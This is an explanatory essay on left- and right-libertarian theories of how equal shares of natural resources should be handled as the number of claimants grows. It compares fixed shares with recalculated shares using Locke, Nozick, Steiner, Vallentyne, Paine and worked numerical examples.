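# Fixed and recalculated equal shares of natural resources when the number of claimants keeps growing

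## Equal claims to things nobody made

Several theories of justice hold that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources because no one made them. The value of each claim depends on how many people have one. If that number keeps growing, these theories need a rule for people who arrive after others have taken their shares. One candidate is a fixed share, which a person acquires once and which later arrivals do not reduce. The other is a recalculated share, which changes whenever the number of claimants changes.

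Much of the philosophical work on this choice comes from left-libertarianism, the view that people fully own themselves and that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way.

### What there is to share

Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, define natural resources as all resources in the world, in their unimproved form, that no human or other worldly agent created. Land, air, water, minerals and physical space all count. A chair does not count, and neither does the fertility a farmer has added to a field, because someone's labour produced them. Abandoned goods also count. If a monk renounces all earthly possessions and nobody else claims them, they again become resources that everyone may claim.

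The pool is the total value of the natural resources to be shared, excluding any value people have added. Separating the two is partly guesswork, and early estimates of the natural part were small. In the *Second Treatise* of 1689, the English philosopher John Locke attributed 90 per cent of the value of the earth's useful products to labour, and on a stricter count 99 per cent for most of them. A century later the pamphleteer Thomas Paine, in *Agrarian Justice*, put the natural part of England's national wealth at 10 per cent. Nobody in this debate proposes sharing all wealth equally, and on figures like these an equal share of the pool would be far smaller than an equal share of all wealth.

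A claimant is a being with a right to an equal share. The literature is mostly about adult humans, though some recent writing discusses digital minds, which run on computer hardware. These minds may have moral status, and they could be copied far faster than people reproduce.

Libertarians of the left and right agree on self-ownership. A full self-owner has the same rights over her body that a car's owner has over the car. Nobody may use her body without her permission, she may sell or give away her services, and anyone who injures her owes her compensation. These rights do not settle who may have the land. Mazor and Vallentyne (2018) point out in *Libertarianism, left and right* that self-ownership does not even guarantee a right to breathe, since the air is not part of anyone's person.

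People therefore need a way to acquire rights over things outside themselves. Appropriation means taking something unowned as one's own property, which goes further than using it. A walker who crosses an open field uses it, whereas a settler who claims the field and keeps the walker out has appropriated it. Right-libertarians allow the settler full ownership with little or no payment to anyone else. Left-libertarians attach an egalitarian condition, and they take its wording from Locke.

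### Enough, and as good

Locke believed that God gave the earth to mankind in common, so he had to explain how one person could own any part of it, even an acorn. He could not require everyone's consent, because people would have starved waiting for it. He argued instead that people own their labour and come to own an unowned thing by mixing their labour with it, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". For example, he wrote that nobody can complain when another man takes a long drink from a river, because a whole river of the same water remains. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso.

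The river comparison works only while there is plenty for everyone. Locke thought the world of his day had enough land for double its inhabitants, and that everyone could still have had as much as they could use if money had not led people to accept much larger holdings. His case for appropriation therefore includes a population figure, but it does not explain what a landowner owes once people outnumber the plots.

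Later writers have filled that gap in very different ways. Some right-libertarians drop the proviso and let first comers take whatever they like. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, keeps it but faces a difficulty about latecomers. Suppose Z is the first person to find too little left to take. Then Y, who took the last piece, wronged Z. But this means that X, who went just before Y, had used up the last permissible chance to appropriate, and so wronged Y. The same reasoning applies to each earlier appropriator, back to the first, so one late arrival seems to invalidate every property title in history. Nozick avoids this result by weakening the proviso. He disregards lost opportunities to appropriate and requires only that people who can no longer use a thing freely are not worse off as a result.

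The weaker condition is easy to satisfy. Mazor and Vallentyne repeat the philosopher G. A. Cohen's objection that one person could take every natural resource on earth and meet Nozick's test by paying everyone else a wage just high enough to match life in a world without property. Such a world would probably be poor, so the wage could be low. A more generous reading requires owners to leave others an adequate amount. Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, objects that this still lets one person keep nearly all of a great abundance, as long as everyone else can get by.

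Steiner and Vallentyne's alternative is the egalitarian proviso, under which nobody may be left with less than an equally valuable share of natural resources. They argue that no human agent created these resources, so nobody has a maker's claim to them, and that arriving first is not a good enough substitute. Paine had similarly argued that because "Man did not make the earth", a farmer owns the improvement but owes the community a ground-rent for the soil.

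This is weak as a reading of Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* notes that Locke speaks of people's shares only three times in discussing appropriation, each time to condemn letting things spoil. Left-libertarians can concede the point, since their argument does not need Locke's authority. The same entry contains a more troublesome objection. Two people stranded together on an island should presumably split it in half. But if one came earlier and has cultivated two-thirds of it, leaving more than enough for the second to live on, a newcomer who demands half seems to be asking too much.

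Excluding improvements from the pool answers part of the objection, because the newcomer then has no claim on the crops or the value added by clearing the ground. If the island's soil is all of one quality, the first settler, who holds two-thirds of it, exceeds an equal share by only a sixth of the soil's unimproved value (two-thirds less a half). It is still fair to ask why a second person's arrival should put the settler in debt, when the holding wronged no one before then.

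### Shares of value, not of acres

Left-libertarians generally compare holdings by value rather than area, because an acre of river bank and an acre of desert are very different things to own. Vallentyne describes the usual measure as competitive value, roughly the price a market or an auction would set. A person may then hold more than others if she pays for the excess. Mazor and Vallentyne explain that in Steiner's version, she pays the market value of the excess to those who have taken less.

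Suppose an equal share is worth 10 units. A farmer holds land worth 16 and a shopkeeper holds a plot worth 4. If the farmer pays the shopkeeper 6, each has 10 and the farm doesn't have to be divided. Different resources can also offset one another, so someone who uses less than her share of the water may burn more than her share of the oil, as long as the total value equals one share. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, would run all such payments through a single global fund.

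Owners could pay for a resource once or keep paying rent on it. Vallentyne, in *Left-Libertarian Theories of Justice*, favours rent where several generations are involved because it can follow the resource's current value, unlike a price paid long ago. Rent also makes recalculation easy to administer, but it does not settle how many people should divide the proceeds.

Some left-libertarians think equal value is the wrong goal. Mazor and Vallentyne describe two people who live on a single resource, manna. One is ill and needs two-thirds of the supply to survive, while the other needs a third. If they split it equally, the first would die. Vallentyne, like the philosopher Michael Otsuka, therefore prefers shares that equalise people's opportunities for wellbeing, which gives more to those with natural disadvantages. New arrivals pose the same problem for either version, and equal value keeps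 the arithmetic simple.

### Ten people, then twenty

Ten claimants share a pool worth 100 units and take 10 each. Then ten more people arrive, through no choice of the first ten, and the pool does not grow.

Under a fixed share, the first ten keep their 10 units each and the newcomers get nothing from the pool. The newcomers need not be destitute, since they can still work for wages, buy land or receive gifts, but they must pay for access to something the first ten got for nothing. Under a recalculated share, all twenty have 5 units each. This doesn't require redividing the land, because each of the original ten can keep land worth 10 and pay one newcomer 5, or pay the rent on that amount.

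Both rules divide the same 100 units among the same twenty people, so the average share is 5. Dilution is the fall in each claimant's share caused by additional claimants. A fixed share protects its holder from dilution by putting the whole shortage on later claimants, whereas recalculation spreads it over everyone.

Vallentyne finds the result of fixed shares hard to believe. If two people divide the world fairly, and two more appear ten years later through no action of the first two, he argues that the division does not stay fair just because it was fair at first. He treats the proviso as a continuing condition of ownership, which an owner can meet at first and later fail to meet. But he also defends letting people appropriate without asking permission on the ground that they need to be able to count on some external things, and a holding that can halve when others arrive is harder to base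 plans on. How much harder depends on how often the number of claimants changes, and by how much.

The two rules can give identical results when the population is stable. Suppose there are always ten claimants to 100 units, one person arrives each time one dies, and the dead person's share returns to the pool. A newcomer then gets 10 units under either rule, by taking the vacant share if shares are fixed or a tenth of the total if they are recalculated. This result depends as much on shares returning to the pool as on the population staying the same size. If people could leave their shares to anyone they liked, a newcomer who was left nothing would have no share under the fixed rule, even if the population never grew.

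Paine's scheme shows how such a return might work, and how little growth in the number of claimants it could accommodate. Paine wanted to collect the natural part of each estate when its owner died. He estimated England's wealth at £1,300 million and assumed that all of it passed to heirs about once every thirty years, or about £43 million a year. A tenth of that, plus a further tenth on estates going to distant relatives and strangers, would raise £5,666,666 a year. Out of this he would pay £10 a year to each of 400,000 people over fifty, and £15 once to each person who claimed it on turning twenty-one, which he expected 90,000 people a year to do. That would leave about £317,000, which he set aside for blind and lame people under fifty.

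Paine worked this out for a population of roughly constant size. If national wealth stayed the same, the leftover money would pay for about 21,000 more young claimants a year, leaving nothing for the blind and lame or any other additional claimants. If the number of people turning twenty-one doubled, the fund would fall more than £1 million short, even before the larger generation began to reach fifty. Someone would then have to choose between reducing everyone's payment and excluding some people.

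The same thing happens to the pool of 100 units if growth is gradual. Suppose one shareholder dies each year while two people arrive. Under the fixed rule, one newcomer takes the vacant 10 units and the other gets nothing, so after ten years there are twenty people and still only ten shares. Under recalculation, each person has 5 units by then. In later years, the fixed rule leaves a growing majority with no share, while the recalculated share keeps shrinking for everyone.

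### What a complete rule has to settle

A rule must specify when shares are set, as well as whether they are fixed or recalculated. They could be set when someone first takes from the resource, when each claimant arrives, when each claimant reaches adulthood (as in Paine's plan) or at regular intervals, though a share that nobody revises for thirty years is fixed for most practical purposes.

A rule for equal shares must specify who counts as a claimant. The first ten people in the example counted only themselves. If they had known that ten more were coming and counted them too, each would have taken 5 at the start and no one would have had to recalculate. But this assumes that people who do not yet exist already have claims, which many libertarians deny.

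In the example, the newcomers also came into existence without anyone choosing to create them. Most new people exist because somebody did choose, which raises the question of who should provide their shares. Under a creator-pays rule, whoever deliberately brings a claimant into existence must provide that claimant's share. If one of the first ten has a child on purpose, the other nine each keep their 10 units and the parent provides the child's share from her own.

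Finally, the rule must set the size of the reserved share, which is the part of the pool set aside either for named claimants or for people who come later. If the first ten people take 8 units each from a pool of 100, they leave 20, which gives ten newcomers 2 each. A reserve of 50 would give all twenty people 5 each, but the first ten would have to live on half the pool before anyone else had arrived. If a hundred newcomers came, they would get half a unit each.

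## Fixing each share when it is first taken

Under the strictest fixed-share rule, a community counts the claimants alive on a set date and divides the value of the pool by their number. Each claimant then takes resources worth that amount and gets permanent title to them, which no later arrival can reduce. Anyone who comes afterwards must get natural resources from an existing owner, by gift, purchase or inheritance.

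If the ten claimants to 100 units had counted a week later, when an eleventh person was present, each of the eleven would have taken about 9.1 units instead of 10, and the twelfth person, instead of the eleventh, would have had to find someone willing to sell. The date of the count matters a great deal to anyone who arrives or is born close to it, as it did when the US Congress closed the original share rolls of Alaska's Native corporations to people born after a cutoff date in 1971.

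Under the strict rule, the founders' heirs may hold the whole pool forever. A milder rule would return each share to the pool when its holder dies.

### Who defends which part

The complete rule seems to have no prominent defender, though its parts do. Permanent title is a right-libertarian idea. According to Mazor and Vallentyne, two of its advocates hold that people can acquire permanent ownership of unowned resources by labouring on them (Murray Rothbard) or by possessing them first (Jan Narveson), with no further condition. Neither limits the first comer to an equal share. Nozick also accepts permanent titles that owners can bequeath, subject to his weak version of the proviso, but he doesn't require an equal initial division either.

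Equal division comes from left-libertarians, who, according to Kogelmann (2018) in *Enough and as Good*, read the proviso as entitling everyone to an equal share of unappropriated resources and no more. In Steiner's version, the first person to appropriate may take no more than the last person does. This fixes the share if "the last person" means the last of those alive at the time, but not if it includes people who arrive later. Mazor and Vallentyne don't have to choose between these readings because they assume a single generation. Steiner and Vallentyne do consider later generations, and they reject permanent title. They make all ownership of natural resources, even purchased ones, conditional on continuing to meet the proviso.

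They do accept that shares are final in a narrower sense. Nobody gets a second share after spending the first, although newcomers can still reduce what a holder has. If two people take 30 each from a pool worth 60 and one of them uses up 20, he can't then ask for half of the remaining 40, because his right was to an equal initial share and he has already had it.

The whole rule therefore combines the left's equal division with the right's permanent title. The two have different justifications, and most of the rule's difficulties come from combining them.

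### Owners who can plan

The most practical argument for a final share is that owners can rely on it. A farmer who might owe more every time her neighbours have children has less reason to drain a field. Nozick lists similar benefits of private property. It tends to put resources in the hands of people who use them well, it lets someone with a new idea try it without first persuading a committee, and it leads some owners to save resources to sell later.

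Schmidtz, in *The Institution of Property*, describes what can happen when nobody has the right to keep others out. On reefs in the Philippines and Tonga, some people fish by pouring bleach into the water, which suffocates the fish so that they float to the surface but also kills the coral. A fisherman who wants to leave the reef to his children can't preserve it by holding back, because others can still use bleach there.

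These are good reasons to let people exclude others from a resource, but weaker reasons to let them do so free of charge. A farmer who pays rent on the part of her land above an equal share still keeps the field and whatever she adds to it. Schmidtz himself thinks it secondary whether the fishermen claim the reef individually or as a group. A fixed share adds certainty that no new payment will ever fall due. That certainty matters a lot if the number of claimants might jump without warning, and much less if it grows predictably by one per cent a year.

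The argument also leaves out people who hold no share. Ten founders can plan with confidence, but the eleventh person has no natural resources to plan with.

### People who were not there

A defender of fixed shares can also argue that latecomers lost nothing when the founders took the land. On Nozick's account, appropriation affects other people by ending their freedom to use a thing, and people who did not yet exist had no such freedom to lose.

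Some libertarians go further. *Intergenerational Distributive Justice* (Wolf 2012) sets out an argument that the only enforceable obligations are negative ones and those that people accept by agreement. On this view, future people can hold neither kind of claim because they do not exist, and writers such as Beckerman and Pasek conclude that libertarian justice does not extend across generations. Even if future people have no rights now, that alone would not justify the fixed-share rule.

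Even if taking the land wronged nobody at the time, the owner must keep excluding each newcomer, who now exists and has the same rights as anyone else. Newcomers' absence at the start may excuse the taking, but it does not excuse their continuing exclusion. To defend that, one must also claim that a title which was good at first stays good whoever arrives later, which is the point in dispute.

Schmidtz quotes the philosopher John Sanders, who asks what argument could oblige the present generation to leave enough for one another but not for later generations. Schmidtz reports that most theorists read the proviso as protecting later generations too. Rothbard and Narveson can avoid Sanders's question because they don't oblige the living to leave anything for one another. Anyone who believes in equal founding shares does impose that obligation, and so has to answer the question.

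### Late arrivals in a rich world

Schmidtz thinks that latecomers fare well. Appropriation reduces the stock of things people can take unowned, he argues, but it increases the stock of things they can own, because owners develop resources and trade the results. He is replying to philosophers such as Judith Thomson, who argue that the world contains finitely many things, so every taking leaves less for others. He asks whether anyone would swap places with the settlers of Jamestown, the English colony founded in 1607. Even the poorest people today, he writes, can expect to live several decades longer than those settlers did, so he thinks that if anyone deserves compensation, it is the people who came first. Jamestown is an awkward case of first appropriation because other people already lived around it, but Schmidtz offers the people who crossed the Bering Strait twelve thousand years ago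 as an alternative.

Schmidtz adds that keeping a resource unowned can leave less of it for later people. By 1968, as few as three to five thousand green turtles may have been left in the wild, where perhaps one hatchling in a thousand survives to adulthood. A farm in the Cayman Islands raised the survival rate of its captive-bred turtles to well over half, and at its peak it reared more than a hundred thousand. He concludes that once a resource becomes scarce, the proviso requires people to appropriate it.

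This is a strong reply to Thomson, but it doesn't fully defend fixed shares, because the alternative to them is another property system, not a wilderness. A newcomer might gather food worth 3 units a year in an unowned world and earn 30 in a developed one. If the owners also paid him 1 unit a year as rent on an equal share, and production did not fall, he would have 31. The rise from 3 to 30 is an excellent reason to have owners, but it doesn't settle who should get the extra unit. A defender of fixed shares would have to show that such payments discourage so much investment that newcomers end up with less overall. Schmidtz's essay defends the right to exclude in general, and he says it does not settle which mix of public and private property is best.

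How well latecomers have done also depends on the comparison, as *Theories of intergenerational justice* (Gosseries, 2008) shows. One version of the proviso requires each generation to leave as much as the first, prehistoric generation took. A modern generation could run down most of what it inherited and still meet that requirement. Another version requires each generation to leave what the next would have inherited if the present one had neither added to the stock nor damaged it. Later people's wealth relative to Jamestown or the Stone Age easily satisfies the first version but is little evidence of whether the second has been met.

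The gains Schmidtz describes also take time, so his argument gives fixed shares the least support when the number of claimants grows fastest. His comparison with Jamestown spans about four centuries, long enough for output to grow much faster than the population. If the number of claimants doubled within a year, there would hardly be any more farms, tools or knowledge, and the newcomers would find much the same 100 units, already owned by others.

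### From Z back to A

Nozick's problem about latecomers bears directly on fixed shares. He points out that if Z, who finds nothing left to take, can undo every title back to that of A, the first appropriator, then the proviso can never have held in a way that gave anyone permanent and inheritable property.

His weaker proviso prevents this chain because it does not count lost chances to appropriate. Z can no longer own a plot, but may still be able to walk, fish or gather on what remains unowned. In that case Y has done nothing wrong, and the chain never starts. He admits that as less land remains unowned, crowding could make the people who use it worse off.

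A fixed-share rule that divides the whole pool leaves no unowned land for Z to use. Anyone defending the rule has to rely on Nozick's other argument, that a system of private property makes up for the loss by producing more, and the gaps in that argument weaken the defense too.

Equal division stops the regress among the founders. When ten people count themselves and each takes a tenth, the last to choose finds as much as the first did, so none of them is in Z's position. If the proviso also protects an eleventh person, the problem returns, but it affects all ten holdings at once instead of working backwards from the most recent. Each founder has 10 units and an equal share among eleven would be about 9.1, so each holds about 0.9 too much. This is a much smaller problem than the loss of every title, and the founders could solve it by paying the eleventh person. To avoid even this problem,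 a defender of fixed shares must hold that the proviso applies only once, when people take their shares, and protects only those present at the time.

It would be simpler to drop the proviso altogether. An essay on the economics website Econlib defends "finders, keepers" partly by arguing that, over time and with large numbers of people, nobody can ever leave enough and as good for everyone who wants it. If the proviso were a real condition of ownership, property would begin with a wrong. Dropping it keeps every existing title valid but also removes the founders' reason for taking only a tenth each.

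### The last water hole

Even Nozick allows a title to be restricted after it is acquired. A person may not appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. Nozick applies the same limit to someone who owns one of several water holes if all the others later dry up, even though the owner acquired his properly and did nothing to cause the drought. Nozick also rules out buying up all the drinkable water, one supply at a time, and ordering a castaway off the only island in the area. He doesn't mention whether the castaway was alive when the owner took the island, and it would be strange if the castaway's right to stay depended on that.

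Nozick describes each title as carrying a "historical shadow" of the proviso. On his theory, an owner's right is limited from the start, rather than unlimited and then overridden in an emergency. This is a substantial concession for someone writing a fixed-share rule, because events after the taking can change what an owner may do with her property, through no fault of her own.

The limit is narrow, though. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, since his purchases left plenty of the same chemicals for everyone else. Nozick adds in a footnote that the desert case would be different if the last water hole had survived because its owner took special precautions. Appropriation violates the limit only if it leaves people worse off than a baseline, roughly what they would have had without it. He thinks this baseline is so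 low, compared with what a society with private property produces, that the limit will matter only in catastrophes and on desert islands. Newcomers with decent jobs could not invoke it, even if they owned little or no land.

Fast population growth might trigger Nozick's limit if it pushed wages below what people could have gathered from unowned land. But that baseline could fall too, because a hundred units of wild land would support ten people much better than a thousand. If the comparison is with an unowned world containing the same number of people, each newcomer has less to complain about as the population grows. Nozick says that fixing the baseline needs more detailed investigation than he can give it. Until someone does that work, nobody can tell how much his limit protects people in a rapidly growing population.

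### Ownership by date of birth

The main objection to fixed shares is that they make a person's ownership of any of the world depend on her date of birth. If two people are alike except that one is born the day before the count and the other the day after, the first gets 10 units and the second gets none. Neither made the land or chose her birthday, so the left-libertarian case for equal shares applies just as well to the younger person as to the older.

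Gosseries quotes a version of this idea from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who holds that private ownership stays legitimate only if each successive generation gets the equivalent of a per capita share of unimproved land. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer put it more starkly, writing that if landowners have a valid right to the whole surface of the earth, everyone else can exist on it "by sufferance only".

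The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack answers Spencer in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Natural Rights and Natural Stuff*. One of his replies comes from Lysander Spooner, an American contemporary of Spencer's, who pointed out that if society owned the land, as Spencer wanted, people would need the government's permission to live on the planet. Mack adds that private owners are often eager to have others on their property. This is a fair objection to collective ownership, but it has less force against a rule under which owners keep their land and pay newcomers, since nobody needs permission to receive a payment.

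Mack also argues that a proviso should protect people from certain kinds of harm rather than from inequality. For example, someone who owns a doughnut-shaped piece of land may not trap a person in the hole. He thinks such a proviso, if well made, deals with Spencer's worry better than equal shares do. Mack can consistently give this reply because he rejects any natural right to an equal share, but a defender of fixed equal shares can't, having already accepted that unequal holdings among the founders would be unjust.

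Mack's other reply is that raw materials have value only because many people have found uses for them and ways of putting them to use. A latecomer who demands an equal share of their market value is therefore asking for part of the product of other people's work. He is right that the value of resources is hard to separate from the value added by labour, but the same point counts against permanent title. If later arrivals open workshops and bid for sites, the price of the founders' land might rise from 100 units to 200. A founder who has left her plot untouched would then hold land worth 20 units instead of 10 because of what the newcomers did.

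Schmidtz's argument suggests a further answer, that being born early has drawbacks too. The Jamestown settlers had land but no modern medicine. This may be reasonable when comparing people across centuries, but it doesn't help with two neighbours born a day apart, who have the same doctors and job market but only one of whom was born in time to be counted.

A person born a day too late for a fixed share will never qualify for one. This weakens the argument a defender might make that any workable rule has to draw lines by date. Voting ages do draw such a line, but a person who is a day too young to vote on election day can vote at the next election.

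### Two founders and nine children

Inheritance weakens the objection, because many latecomers are the children of owners. How much it helps them depends on how many siblings they have.

Ruth and Sam divide 100 units of land and take 50 each. Ruth has one child and Sam has eight, and both leave their land in equal parts to their children. Ruth's child gets 50 units, while each of Sam's gets 6.25. The founders' shares were equal, but after one generation Ruth's heir holds eight times as much as each of Sam's. If both families repeat the pattern, Ruth's only grandchild will still have 50 units and Sam's sixty-four grandchildren will have about 0.78 each.

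The fixed share protected Ruth's family from dilution by Sam's additional children, so all of the dilution fell on Sam's children. If Sam had left everything to his eldest, seven of the nine children would have had no land. Marriage might reduce the inequality a little or increase it, depending on who marries whom.

One can defend this result by saying that Sam knew how much land he had when he decided to have eight children, and that Ruth's child has taken nothing from Sam's children. But Sam's children did not make that decision. Whether Sam should be the one to provide for them is a separate question from whether they should have to make do with less.

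A community could try to prevent the divergence by abolishing inheritance. Steiner and Vallentyne believe that the dead have no rights, so whatever someone still owns at death counts as abandoned and returns to the pool. If Ruth and Sam died on the same day, the nine children could then take about 11.1 units each. But Ruth can avoid this by giving her child, while she is alive, a right to the land that takes effect when she dies. She may then no longer sell the land to anyone else or destroy it, but that would deter few parents.

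An effective limit would therefore have to cover lifetime gifts as well. Steiner and Vallentyne see no need to limit gifts if all that matters is each person's initial share of natural resources, because people who had a fair share before someone else received a gift still have it afterwards. This reasoning fails for Sam's children, because the fixed-share rule gave them no share to begin with. Steiner and Vallentyne also consider a broader test, which counts everything people receive from outside themselves and would tax gifts that take someone above an equal portion. Ruth's child could then receive about 11.1 units tax-free, and the other 38.9 would be taxed at a rate below 100 per cent so that people still had a reason to save and give. But the tax office has to count the children to calculate the 11.1 units, so it would have to recalculate equal shares in each generation.

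## Recalculating every share when someone new arrives

If shares are recalculated whenever someone new arrives, their size always depends on the current number of claimants. Steiner's global fund could then collect payments from people who hold more than their new share, and his joint paper with Vallentyne works out how much each of them would owe.

### Steiner's fund

Steiner starts from an equal right to freedom. Someone who appropriates a field gains an enforceable right to keep everyone else off it, which takes away a freedom the others had. Unless equivalent resources are still open to the others, Steiner argues, the owner has more freedom than they do and owes them compensation. Once people own everything, no such resources are left, so all owners must pay the value of their natural resources into a fund, and everyone everywhere has a right to an equal share of it.

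If ten claimants equally share a pool worth 100 units, a farmer whose land is worth 16 pays in 16 and gets back 10, while someone with no land pays nothing and also gets 10. Tideman and Vallentyne (2001), in *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice*, point out that under equal division a person who holds an equal share owes nothing on balance. They would assess countries in the same way, by the value of the natural resources each has claimed.

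Besides land and minerals, Steiner counts the genetic information that parents pass on to a child as a natural resource, because it came from creatures that were neither persons nor made by anyone. Parents would pay into the fund according to the value of this information, so money would flow from the parents of genetically fortunate children to the parents of less fortunate ones. This charge on genes is separate from the question of who provides the child's own share.

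Steiner's *An Essay on Rights* (1994) rejects any natural right to bequeath, so the property of the dead, including buildings and tools, also returns to the pool. A farmer who dies owning land worth 9 units and a barn worth 4 leaves 13 units for others to claim.

Steiner is less clear about how often he would redivide all this. Anderson (1996), reviewing *An Essay on Rights*, describes a radical redistribution of natural resources "in each generation", in which each person gets an equal share, or its value in money, on reaching adulthood. Steiner's *Capitalism, justice and equal starts* (1987) had already suggested a one-off payment at that age. His 2009 paper sets no interval. Because people come of age on different days, the fund's administrators would have to recalculate shares continually or make some people wait.

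In the 2009 paper, owners' duties have no end date. Steiner says that owners owe redress for "acquiring or retaining" too much. A farmer who took only an equal share therefore owes redress once more claimants arrive, because she is then retaining too much, even though she has acquired nothing since.

### Ninety units and thirty people

Steiner and Vallentyne give the calculation for two generations whose lives overlap. They define a generation as everyone born at exactly the same time, and assume that people appear as adults through natural forces, without anyone deciding to create them. If the pool was originally worth V, and the first generation has n members and the second has m, then members of the first must each give up, or pay for, whatever they hold above V/(n+m).

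In their example, the pool is worth 90 units and the first generation has 10 members, who may hold 9 units each. Then 20 more people arrive. An equal share is now 90/30, or 3 units, so each of the first 10 has 6 too many. Together they give up 60 units, which provides 3 for each of the 20 newcomers.

When m newcomers join n founders, each founder's share falls from V/n to V/(n+m). Together, the founders give up V − nV/(n+m) = mV/(n+m), which is exactly enough to give each newcomer V/(n+m). Nobody has to find extra money as long as the founders still have what they took.

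Equal shares after a recalculation do not give everyone an equal total over a lifetime. In Steiner and Vallentyne's example, everyone lives for 100 years and the second generation appears when the first is 50. Each founder therefore has 9 units for fifty years and 3 units for fifty more. When the founders die, their 30 units return to the pool, so each younger person has 3 units for fifty years and 4.5 for the next fifty. If the value of land lies in each year's use of it, a founder gets 600 unit-years in a lifetime (9 × 50 plus 3 × 50) and a younger person gets 375.

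To equalise those totals, the founders would have to give up all their land at the age of fifty. By then each would have had 450 unit-years, the same total that each of the twenty newcomers would get by holding 4.5 units for a century. Few people would want to force everyone over fifty off the land. Steiner and Vallentyne say in a note that they are inclined to measure opportunities over a whole lifetime, but they leave the measure open. Under their formula, newcomers have an equal share from the day they arrive, and the founders keep the benefit of their head start.

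### Titles with a condition attached

The founders do nothing wrong by taking 9 units each, and for fifty years they owe nobody anything. Each founder can later lose 6 of those units because Steiner and Vallentyne make all ownership of natural resources conditional on the proviso.

An ordinary private deed could create a similar kind of title. In an exchange on the online forum Liberty Matters (2013), Vallentyne imagines a woman who gives her husband full ownership of her land on condition that he pays each of two adult children a third of its competitive rental value every year. Right-libertarians would accept that deed, and he says left-libertarianism merely allows something like it for all natural resources. An opponent in the exchange calls the argument flawed and denies that mankind owns the earth in common. The example shows that someone can own land while owing part of its rent, but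 it depends on an owner having chosen that condition, which nobody did for the earth. The fractions in the deed are also fixed. To match a recalculated share, the husband would have to pay an equal part of the rent to every adult child living that year, however many there were.

Steiner also wants conditional titles because, in his theory, genuine rights can never conflict, since people must be able to carry out all the duties that rights impose. If a founder had an absolute title to 9 units and a newcomer had a right to part of the same land, nobody could respect both. A conditional title avoids this conflict because the founder's right to the excess ends when the newcomer's claim begins. *Comments on Hillel Steiner’s Essay on Rights* (1996) objects that a legal system can tolerate possible conflicts and let judges refine people's rights as disputes arise. That may be good enough for most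 of the law, but if shares changed with every eighteenth birthday, a formula written in advance would prevent many lawsuits.

### When someone has already spent the share

Steiner and Vallentyne make shares conditional, but they also hold that people have a right only to an equal *initial* share. In their example, two people have 30 units each, and the one who uses up 20 gets none of the other's units to replace them. These positions are consistent if the calculation counts everything a person has taken, including what is gone.

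Suppose a third person appears through natural forces. An equal share of the original 60 units falls from 30 to 20. The careful holder gives up 10 of her 30. The spender has also had 30, so he must give up 10 too, which is all he has left. The newcomer gets these 20 units, so each of the three has had 20.

If the spender has used all 30 units, he has none left to give the newcomer. He still owes 10, which he could pay out of savings, since Steiner and Vallentyne accept man-made goods as compensation. If he has no savings, the newcomer is 10 short. The careful holder could give up another 5, leaving her and the newcomer with 15 each. Steiner and Vallentyne take a similar line about children whose parents cannot provide for them, but do not discuss a spendthrift. Denying refills protects careful people from having to replace what a contemporary has squandered, but they may still have to make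 up a newcomer's share after someone else has used it.

For the same reason, Steiner and Vallentyne let the founders in the larger example hold 9 units without compensating anyone, but only if they do not degrade those units. If a founder burns 6 units of oil at forty, she cannot hand them over at fifty, as she could with 6 units of farmland.

Steiner's fund makes the problem sharper because it may pay in cash. He offers a choice between an unconditional basic income and a single initial capital grant. He considers the grant less paternalistic because it lets people decide how soon to use the money and how much risk to take with it. With a stable population, the two can be worth the same. Suppose the fund collects 5 units of rent a year for twenty adults, each of whom is an adult for twenty years, so one person comes of age and one dies every year. The fund can pay each new adult a grant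 of 5, or pay all twenty adults 0.25 a year, which also comes to 5 over twenty years, ignoring interest.

If two people come of age in the same year, the grant gives them 2.5 each, half of what everyone before them got. Under the annual payment, twenty-one people get about 0.24 each that year instead of 0.25. The grant puts the whole reduction on the people who happen to come of age in a crowded year, while the annual payment spreads it over everyone alive.

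The fund might ask earlier recipients to return part of their grants, but many would have spent them and could repay only out of wages. Tideman and Vallentyne rule out taking repayment from wages. In their version people owe rent on the natural resources they hold and nothing on their labour, so a person who holds no resources owes nothing. That leaves a grant that is never revised after it is paid, which makes it a fixed share in the form of money. An annual payment is better suited to recalculation, and Alaska has made one from its oil wealth for decades. Someone who wanted a lump sum could borrow against future payments, although the lender would have to guess how many claimants there would be.

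### How often to count

In Steiner and Vallentyne's model, shares change "when new right-bearing individuals come into existence". Everyone in a generation arrives at the same moment, so recounting the claimants at each arrival is the same as recounting them once per generation. The two are very different in a real population, where people are born at different times.

Suppose the twenty newcomers to the 90-unit pool arrive one per year, at the start of each year. If the fund recalculates at each arrival, the first newcomer gets 90/11, or about 8.2 units, and her share then falls to 3 as the other nineteen arrive. If the fund recalculates only once, at the end of the twenty years, she gets nothing for twenty years and then 3 units. In that case, the twenty newcomers wait a combined 210 years for their shares (20 + 19 + 18 and so on down to 1). If the fund recalculates at the end of every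 year, each newcomer waits one year, for a combined 20 years.

A count at each arrival is the fairest of these but impractical, because in a country where 700,000 people reach adulthood each year, someone does so about every 45 seconds. An annual count gives nearly the same result with far less work, and the fund can make up the difference by paying each newcomer for the part of the year since she came of age. Counting once a generation works like a fixed share between counts, and its only real advantage is that owners know what they owe for twenty or thirty years at a time.

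A yearly count works well only if the number of claimants doesn't change much within a year. If the number could double in a month, a yearly count might leave half of all claimants with nothing for most of the year. A fund could instead recalculate shares whenever the number of claimants had risen by 1 per cent. Each recalculation would reduce existing shares by only about 1 per cent, and a doubling would require about seventy recalculations, however quickly it happened.

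### Land or rent

Steiner and Vallentyne let holders either give up the excess or compensate for it. Giving up land is unusually simple in their example, because each founder can divide a holding of 9 units into three equal plots and hand over two. If only one newcomer arrived, each founder would have to give up a strip worth about 0.8 units, and the newcomer would own ten strips on ten different farms. Mack adds that an equal piece of the earth does little for people who aren't on it or near it.

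Charging rent avoids both difficulties. If land rents for 5 per cent of its value each year, a founder can keep all 9 units and pay 0.30 a year on the 6 that exceed an equal share. The ten founders together pay 3 units a year, so each of the twenty newcomers gets 0.15, which is the annual rent on a plot worth 3. A newcomer who wants to farm can use the payment to rent an average plot, if somebody is willing to let one. A single payment of 6 from each founder would also settle these newcomers' claims, but everyone would have to settle again when the next person arrived.

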